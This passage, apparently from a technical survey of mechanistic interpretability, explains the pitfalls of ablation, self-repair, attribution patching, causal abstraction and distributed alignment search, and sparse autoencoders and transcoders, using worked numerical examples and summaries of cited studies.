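If either of two attention heads is enough to produce an output, removing one at a time won't change that output, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither head matters.

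Restoring heads instead of removing them makes each look fully responsible, because with both heads at 0, restoring either one brings the output back to 1. If the output were the smaller of the two heads' values, removing either head would reduce the output to 0, and restoring either alone would have no effect. Running both experiments can therefore distinguish two sufficient causes from two necessary ones, at least when there are only two.

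As the number of components grows, there are soon too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit alone have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample them.

The same thing can happen inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a head that puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions holding the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Attention weights must sum to one, so if a researcher blocks the first position, its weight moves to the second and the output is still 1. The gradient doesn't show the first position's contribution either. The output's sensitivity to position $j$'s score is $s_j(V_j - o)$, where $s_j$ is the weight, $V_j$ the value and $o$ the output. For the first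 position, this is $0.5 \times (1 - 1) = 0$.

### Self-repair

In the two-head example, the second head performed its function throughout. The backup name movers seemed stranger because they changed their behaviour when the main heads were removed. Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and could therefore teach it to cope with damage.

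McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport that Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's score, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

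A later attention layer sometimes compensated by contributing more after the ablation, which is the regrowth the paper's title refers to. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less when the ablation had already reduced it. These two responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

The second response doesn't require a spare mechanism. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3.

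Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 and its ablation lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many late heads in several model families showed it, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

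Some of the repair turned out to be a side effect of arithmetic. The rescaling after the last layer divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens that vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything left gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

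For example, if a last-layer head contributes 0.5 to a token's score of 10, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ 1.02, the score changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. The measured drop is nearly 40% smaller than the head's contribution, even though no other component has taken over its role. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that this rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair. In one head they examined closely, rescaling amplified the remaining scores on every token they tested after zero ablation, and on about 91% after patching from random text. Zero ablation is therefore a particularly bad way to measure a head's importance.

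On more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even when nothing has been ablated. They also began moving names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the input that the main name movers normally receive. A simple explanation is that both groups respond to the same cue, and whichever head comes first removes it. The backups would then be ordinary name movers that are normally inactive on the indirect-object sentences because earlier heads have already removed the cue.

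Because repair is incomplete, researchers can usually still find a circuit's most important components, whose effects are large enough to stand out even after repair hides a good part of them. Borderline components are easier to misclassify, because the amount of repair varies and can put them on the wrong side of the cutoff.

### Layers that undo each other

Compensation also occurs in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's contribution partly opposed that of the layer before it. The cosine similarity averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 in some places. Layers farther apart did not oppose each other on average.

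This pattern could come from a shared cause rather than from one layer responding to the other. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input up or down. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it could make the next layer add some of it back, although removing it puts the model in states it never reaches in normal use.

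The correction is also selective. Among the directions that made up most of a layer's contribution, the researchers found one cluster that the next layer cancelled almost exactly and another that it strengthened by about half. They suggest that each layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones, but they did not test this directly.

Whatever its cause, the pattern makes ablation results harder to interpret. Removing a layer also stops the next layer from counteracting it, so the change in output reflects the loss of both the layer's contribution and the correction to it. GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern. The best-known circuit in the field was found in GPT-2, so methods that worked there need to be tested again on newer models, where this kind of interaction is common.

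### Attribution patching

Patching needs one forward pass for every component tested. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family has 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each position separately, so patching them one by one is impractical.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial n}$$

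Attribution patching estimates the effect of changing an activation by multiplying the size of the change by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output initially changes with the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component on a pair of prompts. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe gradients as a quick first screen, followed by direct interventions on the highest-scoring components. The attribution graphs covered in a later section rely on a related shortcut.

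Patching only the high-scoring components catches false positives, since it shows which of them have no real effect. It misses false negatives because components whose scores are mistakenly near zero are never patched.

Saturation causes errors in gradient estimates. A sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and it is almost flat for large inputs. Moving its input from 6 to 0 changes the output from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of about 0.50. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is $-6 \times 0.0025$, or about −0.015, which is more than thirty times too small. Moving the input from 0 to 6 instead makes the estimate too large, because the slope at 0 is 0.25, which gives an estimate of 1.5 for a true change of about 0.50.

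Attention weights saturate in the same way, and Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among the parts of attention heads that determine those weights. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly after each change and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all such components together, and in an example from a 12-billion-parameter model it accounted for most of the improvement. Saturated attention matters less for some other interventions. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a whole internal state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen.

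Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation can also cause false negatives. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by just 5%, the estimate is about 0.0025, twenty times too small. They address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that the two parts can't cancel in every estimate. This takes an extra backward pass per layer. They also patched random groups of the low-scoring components together to estimate how much they had still missed.

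Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a more general correction that adds the curvature of the output measure:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{I} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to it. The correction doesn't require the whole of $H$, and computing it takes about three times as long as one backward pass. For large changes, the method divides the move into several steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at each. The sigmoid shows why the steps are needed:

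| Estimate of the change from 6 to 0 | Value |
|---|---|
| True change | −0.498 |
| Slope at 6 | −0.015 |
| Slope at the midpoint, 3 | −0.271 |
| Slope and curvature at 6 | −0.059 |
| Slope and curvature in three steps, at 6, 4 and 2 | −0.449 |

A single correction hardly helps, because the curvature at 6 is also close to zero. But it can still show that the estimate is in trouble. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and treat a ratio near or above 1 as a warning sign, and here the ratio is about 3.

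In real networks, they found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to a change, rather than from the curvature of the changed unit itself. The two kinds of curvature differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the unit's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. With five steps, their method reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, a model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They estimate that integrated gradients would need about 25 GPU-days per task on the same model.

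All these corrections bring the estimate closer to the effect of patching one component. In the example where the output is the larger of two heads, patching one head has no effect, so even a perfect estimate would be zero.

### Unstable scores and misplaced edits

A circuit's score depends on every choice made in the ablations used to compute it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that these scores are unstable, and Zhang and Wang cite further work that documents instability when researchers vary the prompts or search settings. This is expected because different replacement values remove different information and rescale the residual stream by different amounts. The same score, such as 87%, may therefore describe different properties under different procedures. Scores are useful for comparing circuits tested with the same procedure, and they should be reported with that procedure.

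A larger model may use a different circuit for the same task. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads with direct effects on the answer. Some of those heads did not attend to either name, so they were not simple name movers.

Model editing is a practical way to test whether localisation has found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that localisation does not predict where editing works. Even if patching shows that a fact passes through a certain layer, changing that layer's weights may not be a good way to change the fact.

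Patching may not identify the best place to edit a model. It finds activations that carry information under the present weights, whereas an edit can work wherever new weights can produce the desired output. For example, a later layer can override an answer that an earlier layer supplied. Mueller and colleagues therefore advise people who want to edit a model to judge candidate locations mainly by how well the edits perform, including on inputs whose outputs should not change. A successful edit is weak evidence that the original computation took place at the edited location.

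## Matching a network to a causal model

Patching can show that a component matters to an output, but not what the component computes. To test a claim about what it computes, researchers write the claim as a small causal model, work out the model's prediction for a particular patch, and check whether the network behaves as predicted.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It might first compute $a+b$ and then add $c$, or first compute $b+c$ and then add $a$. Both procedures give the right sum for every input, so we can't tell from the network's outputs alone which one it uses.

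An interchange intervention can. This is a patch from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base, at the location thought to hold the intermediate sum. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), the two hypotheses predict different outputs:

| Hypothesis | Copied from the source | Left over from the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ first | 4 + 5 = 9 | $c$ = 3 | 12 |
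| $b+c$ first | 5 + 7 = 12 | $a$ = 1 | 13 |

If the network output 6, the sum of the base input, the swap would have had no effect. In ordinary patching, any change in the output counts as an effect, but this test succeeds only if the network outputs the number the causal model predicts.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the network gives the predicted output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it over all pairs of base $b$ and source $s$. With $A$ for the algorithm, $P$ for one of its variables, $N$ for the network, $V$ for the location matched to $P$, and $n$ for the number of possible inputs,

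$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s}\mathbb{1}\Big[A\big(b \mid do(P \leftarrow P(s))\big) = N\big(b \mid do(V \leftarrow V(s))\big)\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Real networks have too many possible inputs to test every pair, so researchers sample pairs. A score of 1 is perfect, but guessing scores about ½ on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers.

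The test separates the two hypotheses only once the location is fixed. Suppose a layer holds $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three neurons, and the next layer adds all three. Swapping the first two neurons together gives 12, and swapping the last two gives 13. Both hypotheses then score perfectly, at different locations, although the network never computes either partial sum.

### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond alike to matched interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

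$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ turns $i$ into an intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ turns activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and translating the result with $\tau$ must give the same answer as translating the intervention with $\omega$ and running the algorithm under it.

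Geiger and colleagues' main example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. It shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They describe a hand-built network whose first layer contains the neurons $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both neurons are 0 if the first two objects are the same, and otherwise exactly one is positive. So $\tau$ sets the variable "the first pair matches" to 1 when the two neurons are equal, and discards how different the objects are. An abstraction can lose this kind of detail as long as the algorithm still predicts the effects of interventions.

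### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm this neatly. Geiger and others had earlier studied a network that learned the same puzzle by gradient descent, and they found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. The algorithm did fit once they rotated the axes of a hidden layer so that each new axis was a mixture of neurons.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer, and the number of directions that will hold each variable. For one direction $v$ of length 1, the swap is

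$$h' = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on the base and the source. It replaces the base's component along $v$ with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone. Gradient descent then adjusts $v$, but not the network's weights, until the outputs after swapping agree with the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The researcher measures IIA on pairs held back from this fitting.

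The best-known application to a language model used Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in 2023. The model's task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, report an IIA of around 85%, even on inputs unlike those used for fitting. Geiger and colleagues list further work that used various linear maps to find causal variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax, and tracking which attribute belongs to which entity.

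The search must start from a candidate algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose one. A high IIA shows that one candidate fits somewhere in the network, but other candidates might fit too.

### Counting every match in a small network

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or.

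They first searched for circuits by deleting parts of the network in every possible combination and keeping each subnetwork that still computed exclusive-or correctly. For each of these circuits, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They also started from algorithms, taking two ways of building exclusive-or out of simpler gates and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. Even after dropping redundant mappings, they found 159 with perfect IIA, including mappings for both algorithms.

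Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are undercounts because the search skipped the densest circuits in these runs.

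Some of the rival readings counted in these totals differ only slightly. For another exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues print all 24 readings of a single circuit, two of which differ only in how they label one neuron. That neuron's inputs are a NAND gate, which is off only when both of the network's inputs are on, and a NOR gate, which is on only when both are off. The neuron computes "NAND or NOR" in one reading and copies NAND in the other. NAND is on whenever NOR is on, so the two labels never disagree in an ordinary run. An interchange intervention could separate them by swapping a NOR value of 1 into a run where NAND is 0.

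Other conflicts are harder to dismiss. One first-layer neuron in the same circuit counts as a NAND gate or a NOR gate depending on the threshold between its low and high activations. The 159 mappings had already passed every swap of a single variable, so repeating those swaps can't rule any of them out.

It is unclear whether this carries over to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four, so networks with less spare capacity may have fewer explanations. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so this is better evidence that the problem persists with realistic data than that it persists in large networks.

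A researcher who only wants to predict and control a network may not mind having several explanations that all work, but this is a problem for someone who wants to know how the network does the task. Choosing the smallest circuit is a weak solution, because an explanation isn't false just because another has one fewer node.

### What happens if any map is allowed

A rotation is a restrictive kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, a match tells us almost nothing. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

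- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gets the task right on every input.

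Then any algorithm that solves the same task is an abstraction of the network, because each layer has an invertible map under which every interchange intervention gives the result the algorithm predicts.

The proof builds a map that works as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct activation in a layer, so the map can recode these activations so that every coordinate identifies the whole input. It assigns one coordinate to the algorithm's variable. Swapping that coordinate between two runs creates a mixture that no ordinary input produces. The map can send this mixture to any unused activation, including one that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. In the addition example, the map would send a mixture of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7) to an activation that yields 12, or to one that yields 13 to support the other hypothesis.

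Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem establishes that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples or that it would work on new ones. They therefore ran experiments in which the map was a neural network that can be run backwards.

For the puzzle about pairs, they trained small three-layer networks. With rotations, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stores its intermediate results. With the non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. The non-linear maps even reached over 80% on networks with random weights, on a task where guessing would get about 50%. The exception was an algorithm that stored the first object unchanged and did everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every map. The theorem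 covers this algorithm too, and further tests suggested that the learned map was too small to find the match.

They then used the Mary and John task with open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the repeated name had come first or second. Non-linear maps matched it to models with random weights at every size, with an IIA of 100%. The theorem doesn't predict this, since it assumes a network that solves the task. This is probably because random layers still preserve most of the information in the text, so the map can work out the answer itself.

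The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at the task about 3,000 steps into training. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, even before that point. Rotations scored poorly at first and improved roughly in line with the model. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that the model stores the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

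The non-linear maps did fail one further test. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that had not been used to fit the map. The perfect scores had been for new sentences with familiar names.

These results leave researchers with the dilemma in the paper's title. If they allow only linear maps, they will miss any variable that a network stores in another way, and researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. If they allow every map, a match is nearly guaranteed. An earlier dispute over probes raised the same problem, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task from activations that merely contain the raw information. That dispute ended without agreement on how powerful a probe should be.

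### The argument over subspace illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that, even with a linear map, swapping a subspace can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion.

Their toy network copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units, $H_1 = x$, $H_2 = 0$ and $H_3 = x$, and its output is $0 \cdot H_1 + 2 \cdot H_2 + 1 \cdot H_3$. In an ordinary run, only $H_3$ contributes to the output. The next table uses a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

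| Run | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap along $H_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap along the direction midway between $H_1$ and $H_2$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps give the source's output, so both have a perfect IIA. But the second works only because its direction mixes $H_1$, which varies with the input but has no influence on the output, with $H_2$, which influences the output but never varies. Swapping along this direction takes the difference between the two inputs from $H_1$ and adds half of it to $H_2$, whose weight of 2 then restores the full difference in the output. Someone who saw only the score would wrongly conclude that the network carries $x$ along this direction.

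To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that the next layer's weights map to zero and the remainder. They then repeat the swap using only the remainder. If the effect shrinks greatly, they count the original result as an illusion.

Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, replied that this test rejects good explanations. Even when applied to $H_3$, the direction everyone agrees is correct, the test reduces the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8. This problem is general because activations vary in many directions that the next layer ignores, and a direction that carries information will usually overlap with some of them. They think these cases reflect how networks represent things and shouldn't be called illusions.

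The figure of 1.8 depends on scaling, though. The part of the direction that remains after the split is shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. They expected that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss completely. Without rescaling, the swap along $H_3$ gives 1.8 and the misleading swap gives 2.6, so the test flags both. Both give 5 with rescaling, and the test clears them. The test fails to distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in either case, which supports the reply's conclusion but not all of its arithmetic.

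The two sides also disagreed about real models. Makelov and colleagues reported illusions in GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the directions found in the model's MLP layers had an IIA between 0% and 4.2%, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, the fraction by which a swap reduced the gap between the two names' scores. A swap can narrow that gap considerably and still leave the right name ahead, so a direction can score well on this measure and have an IIA near zero.

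The reply doesn't resolve their underlying worry. In the toy network, the misleading swap does control the output, so it is enough for anyone who wants only that control. But it suggests that information takes a route it doesn't take when nobody intervenes. IIA can't detect this because it compares only outputs. Checking $H_2$ in ordinary runs does reveal it, because $H_2$ is always 0 there.

### Choosing maps by how well they generalise

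Philosophers encountered the problem of too many matches long before interpretability researchers did. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. The usual reply was that the mapping must preserve causal and counterfactual relations. Geiger and colleagues read the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of the argument, because it holds even for mappings that preserve both.

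They accept the result. They say a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some map from a permitted class, and they are willing to leave that class unrestricted. But they hold that some true claims of this kind explain nothing.

They illustrate this with another circuit for the puzzle about pairs, which computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. It also checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses the result. With a suitable map, this circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. The map defines "the second pair matches" as whether the final answer agrees with the unused check, which is logically correct. But setting the variable "the first pair matches" requires replacing the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer. Most people would say the circuit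 doesn't really use the two-step algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

They argue that it would be hard to ask for more than a perfect match if the aim were to describe one fixed network on a fixed list of inputs. In practice, people see only a sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. Tasks are also open-ended. A child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results should also manage it with arrows pointing up and down, but only if the child's mind feeds the arrows into the same comparison. A match supports such a prediction only if the variables correspond to something the system uses when it handles a new case.

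This gives a reason to prefer some maps to others without assuming that all representations are linear. The non-linear maps in the Pythia experiments matched the algorithm on familiar names but failed on new ones, so they did not show how the model handles names in general. Linear maps have a better record so far. Geiger and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how well models would do on altered versions of a task, such as the price question with the price in Turkish lira. They also say that nobody has yet shown a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but most of the studies they list looked only for linear maps, which weakens this evidence. Geiger and colleagues expect the right class of maps to differ between kinds of system and kinds of task.

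They are less convincing when they suggest that the theorem's maps are too contrived to learn in practice. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks failed to learn the required interventions. These networks did fail for the algorithm that stored the first object, but the same kind of network learned near-perfect maps for the other two algorithms in that experiment.

Testing on new inputs also can't always decide between rival mappings. It can rule out a mapping that fits only the examples used to find it, but two algorithms that hold on every input will both pass. Exclusive-or, for example, has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, and the rival mappings that Méloux and colleagues counted are correct on all of them.

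## Sparse replacement models

Researchers can use distributed alignment search only to look for a variable they have already proposed. Sparse dictionary methods instead break a network's activations into a large set of candidate variables, and researchers work out afterwards what each one stands for.

### Why single neurons are poor units

A small example shows how superposition would make a single neuron respond to several unrelated concepts. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the others:

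$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the neurons' values are (1, 0). A later layer can read each feature by taking the dot product of these values with that feature's direction. The result is 1 for the first feature and −½ for the other two, and a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the two false readings. The first neuron's value changes when any of the three features is active, so someone watching only that neuron would see it respond to all of them.

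If the first two features are active together, each reads ½ instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, which makes the interference smaller. If networks use superposition, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons, and for a description in which only a few directions are active on any token.

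### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the usual form. For an activation vector $x$, an encoder computes the strength $z$ of every feature, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

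The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, and there are many more of them than $x$ has dimensions. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero but also weakens the ones that should be active. Gao and colleagues avoided this side effect by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

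This objective includes no measure of meaning. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Gao and colleagues point out that, with unlimited features, an autoencoder could satisfy the objective without revealing any structure, by using a single active feature to reconstruct each activation perfectly.

### What the reconstruction misses

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one late layer of GPT-4. When they replaced that layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a language model trained with about 10% of its compute.

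The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the loss added by the reconstruction with the loss added by setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing a layer of the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. If zeroing added 10 units of loss, a reconstruction that scored 98.2% would still add 0.18 units, which can be the difference between a strong model and a much weaker one.

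A larger dictionary reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves fitted better if they assumed a floor below which the error would not fall. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map, to find out what the error consists of. They used autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, and a similar map explained 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length.

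The predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, as expected if it contained features the autoencoder had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size at a fixed level of sparsity. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the two parts separately, the unpredictable part was harder to reconstruct and its features were less interpretable. Both parts hurt the model's predictions in proportion to their size. Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

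One possible remedy is to train the autoencoder to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, this loses less performance at the same sparsity. But the simplest version learns different features with different random seeds and sends the computation along different routes. A penalty for errors in later activations is meant to prevent this.

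### From autoencoders to transcoders

Even a perfect autoencoder describes only what a layer's activations contain. To learn how one feature produces another, a researcher still has to trace the computation through the MLP between them, where each feature may involve many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Patching can show that this happens on one prompt, but not whether Polish surnames always activate the later feature or whether English surnames would too.

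A transcoder replaces the MLP itself. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an autoencoder's, but it reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to produce the MLP's output:

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1$$

The gain is that connections between features become simple. Let $d_s$ be the decoder direction of an earlier feature $s$ and $e_t$ the encoder direction of a later feature $t$. The direct contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ at the same token is

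$$z_s(x)\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Only the first factor, the earlier feature's strength, depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.4, the earlier feature contributes 1.2 whenever its strength is 3 and 2.0 whenever its strength is 5. Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as autoencoders. In a blind comparison, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

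Ameisen and colleagues went a step further with the cross-layer transcoder. Models often repeat or amplify the same information over many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then needs a separate feature for every repeat. A cross-layer feature reads the residual stream once, at its own layer, and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the real MLP output there,

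$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. The loss sums over all layers and, within each layer, over all features $i$:

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

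Here $c$ is a constant. The tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active features and does little to weaken strong ones.

In one comparison, explanations built from cross-layer features had an average path length of 2.3 steps from prompt to output, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. The cross-layer version is easier to read but may be less accurate. The per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if the original model does this, the cross-layer version does not show it. The next section describes a small Boolean network in which a transcoder skips a step in the same way.

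### A replacement model for one prompt

The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP layer, while attention runs as usual. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones, so the transcoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for a single prompt. It keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed, along with the factors the original divides by when it rescales the residual stream, and adds a correction for each transcoder error. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, it matches the original only on that prompt, because the corrections are specific to that prompt. The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, since a transcoder that output only zeros would match just as well once corrected.

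What the construction does achieve is linearity. With attention and rescaling fixed, the only nonlinear operation left is each feature's own threshold.

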